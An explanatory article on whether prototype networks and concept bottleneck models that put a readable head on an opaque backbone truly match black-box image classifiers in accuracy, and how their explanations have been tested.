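# Accuracy parity in vision models that put an interpretable head on an opaque backbone

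## What a parity claim compares, and how the hybrid models are built

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. Nearly all accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of arithmetic on millions of learned numbers. Nobody can follow that arithmetic and restate it as reasons, which is a problem when a doctor has to act on the result. Some researchers therefore build classifiers whose last steps a person can read. They often make a parity claim, which is a claim that the interpretable model is as accurate as the opaque (black-box) network it is meant to replace.

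Most of the models behind parity claims are hybrids, with an interpretable final part on top of a deep network that remains opaque. How meaningful a parity claim is depends on what the two models being compared have in common.

### Backbone, head and black box

Most image classifiers have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a deep network that turns an image into numerical features, and it does nearly all of the computation. The head turns those features into a class prediction. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical head as one that averages each feature over the whole image and then takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class.

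The backbone usually outputs a coarse grid over the image. Each cell holds a list of unlabelled numbers, often a few hundred, called features. A feature may increase in response to striped wings, or to a mix of stripes, foliage and something we have no word for. Ordinary training does not favour features that are easy to name.

A few thousand bird photographs are too few to train a large backbone well from scratch. Developers therefore start from a network already trained (pretrained) on a bigger task, usually classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. They can then freeze the backbone and train only a new head, or fine-tune the backbone, which means continuing to train it on the new images so that its features shift towards the new task.

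Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary but, going by its documentation, probably simple enough to read. Deep networks are black boxes in the first sense, which is the one that matters here. ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, is a black box even though anyone can download its weights.

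### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is the model from which most later prototype models descend. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced it and tried it mainly on CUB-200-2011 (CUB for short), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019 and often carries that date. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, offer a notation that fits ProtoPNet and its relatives:

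predicted class = h(g(f(x)))

Here x is the image and f is the backbone. The head consists of g, which turns the features into scores for prototypes or named concepts, and h, which turns those scores into a class prediction.

In ProtoPNet, f consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, plus two small extra layers. Chen and colleagues resize each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and f returns a 7 by 7 grid in which each of the 49 cells represents a patch of the photograph. They used cross-validation to choose whether each cell holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

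The function g holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a stored feature vector, here of the same length as one cell of the grid. For every prototype p and every patch z, g measures the distance between the two vectors and turns it into a similarity:

similarity(z, p) = log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

Here, ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite. When the patch and prototype coincide, the distance is zero and the score reaches its maximum, log(1/ε). As they move apart, the fraction approaches 1 and the score falls towards 0.

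Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per patch, which form a small map of where in the image the match lies. The user sees this map as a heat map, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Max pooling keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so h receives one number per prototype, which measures how strongly something like that prototype occurs anywhere in the image.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. A prototype from the head of a clay-colored sparrow has a best match in the photograph that scores 3.954, while the best match for a prototype from the head of a different species, Brewer's sparrow, scores 1.447. If ε is small enough to ignore, the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 for these scores. Inside the model, "this head looks more like that head" means that the lists of numbers representing them are closer together.

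Finally, h computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores for each species, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities. During the first part of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Using only the two sparrow scores, the clay-colored sparrow's sum would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23, and Brewer's sparrow's would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, or about −0.53. In the full model, ten prototypes per species contribute in this way. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scores 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing.

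### Training ProtoPNet

Training has three stages, and developers can cycle through them more than once.

The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together, while the weights in h stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. Training minimises a sum of three terms. The ordinary classification loss grows when the model gives the right species a low probability. A cluster cost grows when a training image has no patch close to any prototype of its own species. A separation cost grows when some patch lies close to a prototype of another species. The optimiser can lower all three by moving the prototypes or by changing f so that patches from the same species land near one another in feature space, and the backbone therefore differs from the original pretrained network by the end of this stage.

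The second stage is prototype projection. After the first stage, a prototype is a point in feature space that may not correspond to any image. Projection replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch from the same species, so users can then see a picture for every prototype. The picture is the smallest rectangle around the region of the training image where the prototype's enlarged similarity map has its top 5% of values.

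Projection alters the model after the backbone has finished learning, so it could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the top two classes are far enough apart in their summed scores. This guarantee is loose, since with ten prototypes per class it requires a gap of roughly 14 or more, which is more than twice the woodpecker's best single match. In practice the cluster cost has to keep prototypes near real patches, and only a test after projection can show how much accuracy is lost.

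The third stage trains only the weights of h, with a penalty that pushes the connections between each prototype and species other than its own from −0.5 towards zero. This is meant to make the model rely less on evidence of the form "this is species A because it does not resemble species B". Chen and colleagues report that the stage also improves accuracy.

### Concept bottleneck models in the same notation

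The other common hybrid replaces pictures with words. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on CUB with 112 yes-or-no bird attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and on knee X-rays with ten clinical signs of arthritis. (Their own notation has only two letters, with the backbone and the concept layer merged into one function.)

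For the birds, f is Inception-v3, another standard network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned end to end. The function g is a single linear layer that maps the backbone's features to 112 attribute scores, and h is another that maps attributes to species. The training data must include both attribute and species labels, which can be used in three ways. Independent training fits h to the true attributes. Sequential training fits h to the attribute scores that g produces. Joint training fits f, g and h together, using a weighted sum of attribute and species errors.

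Because the predicted class depends on the image only through the attribute scores, a user can change the prediction by overwriting a score. If the model has scored a red wing as black, a birder can correct that score and get a new species prediction. A prototype head has no labelled scores to correct.

The table sets out which parts of each model a person can read.

| Part | ProtoPNet | Concept bottleneck model for birds | Can a person read it? |
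|---|---|---|---|
| f | Pretrained network, fine-tuned, plus two small layers | Pretrained Inception-v3, fine-tuned | No |
| g | Similarity of each patch to 2,000 stored vectors | One linear layer, giving 112 attribute scores | Partly: each output has a picture or a name, but the inputs are unnamed features |
| h | One weight per prototype and species | One weight per attribute and species | Yes |

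The step in the middle row, g, is only partly interpretable. In ProtoPNet, g applies a short, checkable formula to vectors a reader can't interpret, and the picture beside a prototype only shows where its vector came from. In the concept model, each output has a name, but the name is only as accurate as the training made it. Koh and colleagues report an average error of about 3% per attribute. The names also don't explain how g gets from features to "black wing". Even h is not always a plain table of weights. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead.

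### The parity claim and what rests on it

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet reaches "comparable accuracy with its analogous non-interpretable counterpart", which is the same base network without the prototype layer. In the body of the paper, they report an accuracy loss of at most 3.5% on birds and at most 3% on a dataset of car models. The 3.5% loss comes from a network whose accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.0%, which means nearly a fifth more errors, and whether that is comparable depends on the use.

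The abstract also contains a stronger claim, that several ProtoPNets combined are "on par with some of the best-performing deep models". This compares a combination of three hybrids, each on a different backbone, with other researchers' published models. The comparison is a fair way to report the combined system's performance, but it cannot isolate any loss of accuracy caused by the prototype layer.

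*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further than earlier claims, reporting that its prototype model consistently outperforms the corresponding non-interpretable networks across several backbones and five datasets of the same fine-grained kind. However, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) calls building truly interpretable models with black-box accuracy an unresolved challenge, and describes prototype models as resting on an often pretrained black-box network.

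The parity claim matters to the debate over whether serious decisions require black boxes. Rudin, who is also an author of the ProtoPNet paper, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Most of the evidence in Rudin's essay comes from tables whose columns already have meaning. For instance, a model of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors. Photographs are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself, so a model must first build features. For images, Rudin relies on prototype networks, which so far "have been trained to be approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they came from.

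Rudin then considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods as well. Under either rule, a parity claim becomes regulatory evidence that someone must be able to check.

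### Head cost

The natural quantity to check is the head cost. Take a hybrid model, and take a matched baseline, meaning a black-box model with the same backbone, pretraining, data, tuning budget and test protocol. Then

head cost = accuracy of the matched baseline − accuracy of the hybrid

in percentage points. A positive head cost means that the readable head loses accuracy, and a negative one means that it gains some.

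The comparison is cleanest when the backbone is frozen, because only the head differs. Janusz and colleagues freeze a pretrained classifier's backbone and replace its head with a prototype head. With ResNet-50 on CUB, they report 84.5% accuracy for the plain network and 82.5% for theirs. If the plain network is the one whose head they replaced, the prototype head lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on CUB, 0.8 on cars and 1.0 on dog breeds. On flowers it raises accuracy by 2.6 points, from 92.8% to 95.4%. The prototype head may suit flowers better, or the plain network may have been trained less carefully on that dataset. The difference in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, so a surprising gain is a reason to check the baseline before crediting the head.

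### An unfair comparison

A parity claim can fail because an unfair comparison produced the wrong number. The hybrid may have had a better backbone, more tuning or easier test images. Each of these is a confound, a difference other than interpretability that could hide a loss in accuracy or produce a gain.

The concept bottleneck experiments show how much the choice of baseline can matter, even within one careful paper. On CUB, the standard model has an error of 17.5%. The joint bottleneck model's error is 2.4 points higher, at 19.9%, and the sequential model's is 6.8 points higher, at 24.3%. Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models overall as comparable to the standard ones, despite the 6.8-point gap. They also trained a black-box model that used the attribute labels as a side task but did not have to pass its predictions through them. Its error was 16.2%, and against that baseline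 the joint model's gap widens from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

The side-task model seems to be the right baseline for a "same data" comparison, because the bottleneck model learned from 112 attribute labels and the standard model had none. Koh and colleagues set the side-task model aside because users cannot correct its concepts. That is a good reason to prefer a bottleneck model in use, but it does not seem to justify measuring the bottleneck's loss of accuracy against the weaker standard model.

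Rerunning the baseline with the same backbone, labels and effort will correct faults of this kind.

### A fair comparison of the wrong thing

Suppose a hybrid model is exactly as accurate as the same backbone with an ordinary head. Writing h₀ for the ordinary head, the comparison is between h₀(f(x)) and h(g(f(x))). Both models use the backbone f, whose features nobody can read, so the difference in accuracy measures only the effect of replacing the head. It does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by making the features readable. Estimating that would require a model whose f is also open to inspection, and that model's accuracy could be close to the black box's or far below it, even though changing the head made no difference.

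A good backbone is also a reason to expect that an interpretable head will lose little accuracy. If f already places the patches of each species in a tight cluster away from the others, then either a weighted sum or the distance to a stored point will separate the species. Almost any sensible head would work in that case, so parity is mostly evidence about f.

ProtoPNet's first training stage pushes f in this direction, since the cluster and separation costs reshape the feature space until distances in it separate the bird species. The opaque backbone may therefore have done some of the work that a user attributes to the prototypes. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) makes a related criticism, that training the backbone and prototypes together makes it impossible to disentangle prototype quality from the backbone's adaptation to the task. Freezing the backbone removes that difficulty,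 but Carretero and colleagues object that the method then explains a representation it cannot reshape, so its prototypes can be no better than the features it inherits. Their own model trains the backbone as well, which is still an ordinary convolutional network.

Accuracy can also stay the same when the interpretable part of a model makes wrong matches. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added noise too faint for a person to see to bird photographs, which made a ProtoPNet match a stored bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the picture with a high similarity score. The model still identified the correct species in all of the altered photographs, so its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The noise was deliberate, so the result is little evidence of how often such matches occur in ordinary use.

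A defender of hybrids can reply that the readable part was never meant to include the backbone. Rudin holds that each domain has to define interpretability for itself, and stresses that a prototype network's explanations are the model's actual computations rather than an account produced afterwards. That is correct for g and h, and whether it is enough to call the model "interpretable" is a separate dispute. Under Rudin's proposed rule, though, a hospital might have to replace a ResNet with an equally accurate ProtoPNet that could contain the same kind of ResNet. If adding the interpretable head doesn't reduce accuracy, that would be a decent argument for the switch when the hospital wants to see which stored cases a prediction drew on. It would not show whether the hospital could manage without a black box.

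## Deciding whether a hybrid counts as inherently interpretable

Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet interpretable, while Baniecki and Biecek call models of its kind uninterpretable. They agree on almost every fact about how such a model works, and both describe an inspectable head on an opaque backbone. They disagree about how much a person understands after inspecting the head.

A person should be able to understand an "inherently interpretable" (or "intrinsically interpretable") model by reading the model itself. Post hoc explanation instead uses a second method to describe what a finished black box does. It is unclear how much of a hybrid a person must be able to read for it to count as inherently interpretable.

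### Explanations that take part in the calculation

Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet is interpretable "in the sense that it has a transparent reasoning process when making predictions". The comparisons that ProtoPNet shows the user are the ones that produced its prediction.

Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always agrees with the black box could use different features to reach the same predictions. Rudin's example is a linear model that ProPublica journalists fitted to imitate COMPAS. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

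Saliency maps have a different fault. They colour the pixels that most influenced a prediction but don't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about attention-based models, which also mark a region of the image. ProtoPNet marks a region and shows a stored case that it resembles, which is closer to how a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with a typical one.

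Neither paper claims that the whole network is readable. Rudin places models on a spectrum, from those where a person understands how all the variables relate jointly to those under a light constraint, such as a risk score that must rise with one variable. An interpretable model usually has a form constrained to be useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For images, Rudin takes the constraint from the way experts explain a classification to each other, by pointing at a part and saying why it matters. ProtoPNet has that form, so it counts as interpretable by this standard. The standard is fairly easy to meet, though, since a model can produce explanations in the same format as an expert's without basing its classifications on the expert's reasons.

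### Comparisons in features nobody can read

Hoffmann and colleagues start from a stricter definition by Gilpin and colleagues, which requires an interpretable system to give descriptions that are simple enough for a person to understand and use a vocabulary the person finds meaningful. Hoffmann and colleagues add that the description must match the model's internal reasoning. From this they derive the condition that ProtoPNet must rate two image patches as similar if and only if a human would.

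A user interprets a prediction by comparing a patch of the new photograph with a patch of a training photograph. This comparison explains the prediction only if the patches look similar to the user because of the same properties that lead the network to score them as similar. Otherwise, the user would have to work out which properties the network used from the convolutional backbone's feature vectors, which nobody can read.

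Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because a single odd case would refute it and even two birders would not agree about every pair of patches. An explanation seems to need something closer to a weaker condition, that the model and its users mostly agree when judging the kinds of image the model will be used on. Researchers can also measure this agreement. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves accept that prototype methods give interpretable decisions in many cases, and they present their paper as a call for caution.

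Baniecki and Biecek go further and call prototype networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They compare them with linear models that have too many coefficients and with very deep decision trees. Both types of model are usually called interpretable, but a large one can be too complex for anyone to understand. They consider prototypes a useful way to visualise a neural network, comparable to the tools used to examine an ordinary ResNet. But they see no stronger guarantee of correctness that would justify preferring prototype networks for high-stakes decisions, and they worry that calling these networks interpretable creates a false sense of security.

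There are positions in between. Zachary Lipton's much-cited analysis of interpretability includes a requirement that every part of a model, including its inputs, be intelligible. ProtoPNet's weights could meet that requirement, but its similarity function could not, because that function takes unnamed features as inputs. Sokol and Vogt distinguish a model that is transparent by design from one that a person can comprehend, so a hybrid could be transparent without being comprehensible. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) take a position close to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, arguing that distance between feature vectors is not enough to guarantee interpretability and that prototype models with convolutional backbones are "currently not inherently self-explainable".

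### What an ordinary linear layer lacks

One way to test the first position is to apply it to a model that nobody wants to call interpretable. The ordinary head of a ResNet-50 works with 2,048 averaged features, a₁ to a₂₀₄₈. Its score for class c is

score(c) = w(c,1) × a₁ + w(c,2) × a₂ + … + w(c,2048) × a₂₀₄₈

plus a constant. Anyone can print every product in this sum. If feature 812 contributes 3.1 to the score for a cardinal, that is a correct statement about how the model reached its answer, and no second model had to guess it. ProtoPNet's last layer is also a weighted sum, with 2,000 inputs. Taking part in the calculation therefore cannot be what separates the two models.

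Chen and colleagues would presumably reply that feature 812 means nothing to a user, whereas a prototype comes with a picture. That seems right, but the claim of interpretability then depends on the picture, or on the concept's name in a concept bottleneck model, and someone has to show that this label is correct.

Prototype projection guarantees only that the stored vector equals the features of one cell in one training photograph. The vector could encode the colour of the crown, the curve of the beak, blurred foliage behind the bird or a texture that no birder would notice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a ProtoPNet as choosing a species because the head in the photograph resembles a stored head of the same species. The word "head" comes from a person looking at the patches. Chen and colleagues trained the network on species labels alone, without body-part annotations,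 so nothing in the training objective ties that prototype to heads.

A developer could also make pictures for ResNet-50 by finding the training patches that most increase feature 812. Chen and colleagues discuss such pictures for other networks and object that these prototypes "do not participate in the actual model computation". The objection is partly fair, since a ProtoPNet prototype has an exact source, while the patches for feature 812 are only examples. However, the ProtoPNet picture doesn't take part in the computation either, because the network uses only the prototype's vector.

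It seems best to treat a hybrid's inherent interpretability as a claim about its labels that researchers have to test on the trained model. For a prototype, the picture implies both that the score came from the highlighted region and that it depends on a resemblance a viewer would recognise. Either claim can be true without the other.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence of resemblance from the training and test patches nearest to several prototypes. The nearest patches showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another and the feet of a gull for a third. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same feature, and that the exceptions are mostly background patches, which their method can remove. They did not quantify this because Broden, the standard labelled dataset for doing so, covers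 scenes and objects rather than bird parts. Checking the nearest patches is also the easiest test to pass, and it doesn't show whether a patch that a person would find just as similar would get a low score.

### Checking the resemblance

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions of their condition on ProtoPNets trained on CUB. The first experiment tested whether a high similarity score implies a visible resemblance, and it produced the earlier example of a head prototype matching a bird's stomach. For a chosen prototype, they searched for noise that raises the score in a new region and lowers it in the region that originally matched. They limited the change in each pixel to 8/255 of its range.

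They then measured how often this works on 200 test photographs that the network classified correctly, using the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. A photograph counted as a success if the noise made at least one of the five match another region better than its original one. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Needing only one prototype out of five makes success easier, but these rates are still very high.

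Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. These drops don't measure how much accuracy a more robust ProtoPNet loses by using an interpretable head, since a black box would probably also lose accuracy under the same training. But a parity claim can't combine the accuracy of the ordinary version with the robustness of the adversarially trained one.

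Hoffmann and colleagues agree that this result is not very surprising, since nearly all deep networks are vulnerable to crafted noise. Their second experiment needs no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, at 20% quality. A hospital could create a similar difference by accident if it collected images of two diseases from two sources. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection, then tested them on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original photographs. The table compares these results with those of their normally trained models. The last column gives the results of a remedy that compresses each training image with 50% probability, regardless of species.

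| Backbone | Normal training, original test photographs | Compressed species, same pattern in the test | Compressed species, original test photographs | Random compression in training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% | 76.30% |

With the compression, the models were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than the normally trained ones, probably because the compression gave the network information about which half of the species list a bird belonged to. Without the compression, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points.

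The explanations did not reveal this. In the published examples, the network matched a patch of a compressed photograph to a sensible-looking prototype with a high score. Without compression, the same patch scored far lower and different prototypes ranked highest, though a person can hardly tell the two versions of the patch apart. Someone checking the explanation would see two similar bird parts and could not tell that the score depended on compression.

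Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment and not the patient's condition, and argues that the problem would have been noticed in an interpretable model. A prototype network might well reveal a printed word, because the heat map could land on it, but the compression experiment suggests that the network can fail to reveal a cue spread thinly over the whole image. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images would cause the same trouble, but they did not test this.

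The remedy made the scores of the top prototypes much less erratic, though some of the problem remained, and accuracy on the original photographs stayed within two points of normal training. But developers have to know about the artefact in advance to apply the remedy.

Neither experiment measures how often an ordinary, unaltered photograph gets a misleading match. Estimating that would take a large sample of matches and an independent account of what each prototype responds to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a way to get that account. The general method, as Xu-Darme and colleagues describe it, is to alter properties such as colour or shape across the image and record how each prototype's score changes. If a score drops sharply when the colours change but barely changes when the shapes do, a user can treat the prototype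 as a colour detector, whatever its picture seems to show. This gives the prototype a better label, but it requires post hoc analysis of the trained network.

### Training against the gap

The developers of PIP-Net, a later prototype network, tried to close the gap between the two kinds of similarity during training. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, PIP-Net makes two altered versions of each training image and passes both through the backbone. An alignment loss then penalises the network when corresponding parts of the two versions get different features:

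alignment loss = −Σᵢ log(z′ᵢ · z″ᵢ)

Here z′ᵢ and z″ᵢ are the features of part i in the two versions, and their dot product is large when they agree. If the alterations are ones people ignore, such as a slight shift in colour, the network learns to ignore them too. A second loss trains the network to use all its prototypes, which prevents it from minimising the first loss by giving every patch the same features.

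This is a sensible reply to Hoffmann and colleagues, and it addresses the cause of the problem rather than how prototypes are displayed. But how much it covers depends on which alterations are used in training. A network trained with colour shifts may still be sensitive to JPEG compression unless training includes compression too. PIP-Net also drops prototype projection. Its prototypes are outputs of the backbone, and users learn what one means from the training patches that score highest on it. A developer could make the same kind of pictures for any feature of a ResNet.

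Baniecki and Biecek tested how far users can rely on PIP-Net's explanations. They trained it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. Then they continued training with a hidden trigger, a small patch in one corner of the image meant to reverse the prediction while changing the explanation as little as possible. On skin lesions, with a convolutional backbone (ConvNeXt-T), accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 87.6% to 87.5%, and the trigger changed 91.0% of predictions. On X-rays, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.2%, and the trigger changed 83.6% of predictions.

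In the successful examples, the highlighted patches did not include the trigger. In others the attack failed, and the model either kept its prediction or highlighted the trigger as a reason for the change. The attacker needs control over training, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that its developers trained honestly. It does show that a PIP-Net can keep its accuracy while its explanation leaves out the trigger that changed the prediction.

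PIP-Net should abstain on images unlike its training data. In a test that involved no attack, Baniecki and Biecek gave photographs of birds to the skin and bone models, which treated about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prototype stands for a recognisable medical feature.

### Checking the highlighted region

ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 similarity map to fit the photograph, as if each cell summarised only the pixels directly beneath it. But every convolutional layer mixes neighbouring positions, and after dozens of layers a single cell may depend on the entire photograph. A high score in the cell over a bird's head could therefore come partly from a branch in the corner.

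Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, give this fault a definition. Let s(x) be a prototype's similarity map for the photograph x, and let x̄ be any version of x that differs only outside the highlighted region. The spatial misalignment is

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

where the maximum runs over all such versions x̄. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the highlighted region can affect the map. A large Δ means that the region leaves out something the scores depend on.

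Nobody can try every possible x̄, so Sacha and colleagues search for a damaging one. For each CUB test photograph, they take the highest-scoring prototype, draw the box a user would see, and alter the pixels outside the box step by step to lower the score. They record how far the box moves, what fraction of its score the prototype loses, how many prototypes from other species overtake it, and how much the model's accuracy drops. In one of their examples, the score drops by 75% although the pixels inside the box stay the same.

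Sacha and colleagues compared four prototype models on ResNet-34 backbones. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box, and TesNet was the least vulnerable. They suspect the main reason is TesNet's similarity function, which projects patches onto the prototype instead of measuring distance. These results are for a worst case, since an attacker chooses the background.

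In a test closer to normal use, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the pixels that a heat map ranks as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recorded the average share of the prototype's similarity score that remained. A value near 1 means that the pixels hardly affected the score, so the heat map pointed to the wrong place. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which feeds its prototype scores into a decision tree. For comparison, they used random pixels and prototype relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network's layers to the pixels. The table gives their results for test photographs, all with ResNet-50 backbones.

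| Model and images | Built-in heat map | Relevance propagation | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds cropped to fill the frame | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, full photographs of birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The values vary widely between images, with standard deviations of up to about 0.3. Still, ProtoTree's built-in heat map is barely better than random pixels, and so is ProtoPNet's on cars. Results on the cropped birds look better, probably because the bird fills the frame, so even a misplaced highlight is likely to land on it.

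The error can make a model look worse than it is. The built-in method placed 51.9% of ProtoTree's highlighted patches in test photographs almost entirely on the background, while relevance propagation placed 0.5% there. A user of the built-in method would have concluded that the model was comparing branches when it was mostly using the bird. For ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, the share fell only from 23.3% to 16.6%, so part of that model's apparent reliance on the background may be real.

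Prototype scores seem to depend mainly on small regions of the image, which gives some support to defenders of prototypes, but the built-in heat map often highlights the wrong regions. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, blacking out less than 2% of the image in the training photographs that supply its pictures removed over 80% of the score on average when relevance propagation was used to choose the pixels. ProtoPNet on VGG-19 and ProtoTree needed around 7%.

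However, replacing the heat map with relevance propagation weakens the original argument for inherent interpretability. Relevance propagation is a post-hoc method that works through the opaque backbone, so the explanation combines an exact score with an estimate of where that score came from. Rudin preferred prototype networks because their users would not have to depend on such estimates.

Sacha and colleagues changed the model to make the simple heat map more accurate. During training, they passed each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of the training images with noise or grey. This improved alignment in all four models, most of all in ProtoPNet, but the second pass added about 40% to training time. The method works mostly by constraining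 the backbone, which suggests that a correct label for the head depends on how the backbone behaves.

Even a perfectly placed box does not prove the other claim. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that proving a model looks at the bird does not prove that it uses information a person would understand.

### Scores for prototype quality

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two scores for prototypes, based on the body parts that annotators marked in the CUB photographs. The consistency score measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs, and the stability score measures whether it still matches that part after the image is slightly perturbed. Turbé and colleagues later assessed transformer-based prototype models on these and related properties.

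Consistency is useful to measure because a prototype that lands on the head in nearly every photograph can reasonably be called a head prototype. But a prototype that responds to red plumage on the head and one that responds to the shape of the beak could get the same consistency score, and a birder would want to know which is which. The prototypes in the ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on compressed photographs could in principle land on the head every time and still get much of their similarity from the compression. A 2025 proposal by Pach and colleagues partly addresses this by separating colour from other visual features, as well as aligning prototypes with parts of the object.

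Both scores also rely on a heat map to locate the prototype. If the heat map is as inaccurate as ProtoTree's, a low consistency score might be due to the heat map rather than the prototype, so the developers would have to check the heat map first.

These scores become harder to interpret when developers tune a model to improve them. If a model is trained for stability and then scores well on it, it has learned to resist that kind of perturbation, which is useful, but the score is weaker evidence that it resists other kinds. For a parity claim, the accuracy and the interpretability score must also come from the same trained model. Otherwise, a developer could report the accuracy of one version and the better prototype scores of another.

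### Names instead of pictures

Concept bottleneck models are easier to check than prototype networks. A person can compare a "black wing" score with each photograph, and CUB already includes attribute labels for this. No equivalent labels exist for "looks like this patch". Baniecki and Biecek find concept bottleneck models conceptually more interpretable and robust than prototype networks, partly because any shortcut through the concept layer would involve a named concept. They did not attack such a model themselves, and they knew of no work on backdoor attacks against one.

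A score may still not measure the attribute it is named after. An average error of a few percent doesn't rule this out, because a model that never reports an attribute found in only 5% of photographs has an error of just 5% on that attribute. Even when the score is correct, the backbone may have recognised the species first and inferred the wing colour from it, or used the score to carry other information about the species (leakage). The last layer would look equally readable in all of these cases.

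### Asking people

Users are easily misled when they judge whether an explanation is understandable. Baniecki and Biecek stress visual confirmation bias, in which people who have been told that two patches match tend to find a reason why. They demonstrate it with a bird classifier whose explanations are pictures of cars, where an observer can still persuade themselves that a bird's belly resembles a headlight. Asking people whether pairs of patches look alike will therefore tend to make the model seem more interpretable than it is.

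HIVE, a large human study that Kim and colleagues ran in 2022, compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc saliency method. They found that both kinds of explanation made people trust even wrong predictions, and that neither helped them enough in telling right predictions from wrong ones. Building the comparison with prototypes into the model therefore did not by itself protect users from misplaced trust.

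Rudin points out that researchers usually show saliency maps only for the correct class, which hides the fact that the map for a wrong class may look just as convincing. A fair study of prototypes would include the model's mistakes and the runner-up species, and would ask participants to predict something they could get wrong, such as which of several prototypes the network scored highest. If people who see the explanations cannot do this better than people who see only the photographs, they have not learned from the labels how the network compares images, even if each pair of patches looks sensible.

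## Matching the backbone and its pretraining

The accuracy gap between an interpretable model and its opaque counterpart isolates the effect of the head only if both models start from the same features. Papers often identify a backbone by its architecture, such as ResNet-50, but its features also depend on its weights, and therefore on the images it was trained on.

### What both models need to share

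A matched baseline needs the same architecture, size and pretrained weights. The name of the pretraining dataset doesn't always identify the weights. Carretero and colleagues take their ImageNet weights from torchvision, a software library that labels weights by version, and use version 2 for their ResNets and version 1 for their other backbones. Two researchers could therefore both report an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 but start from different features.

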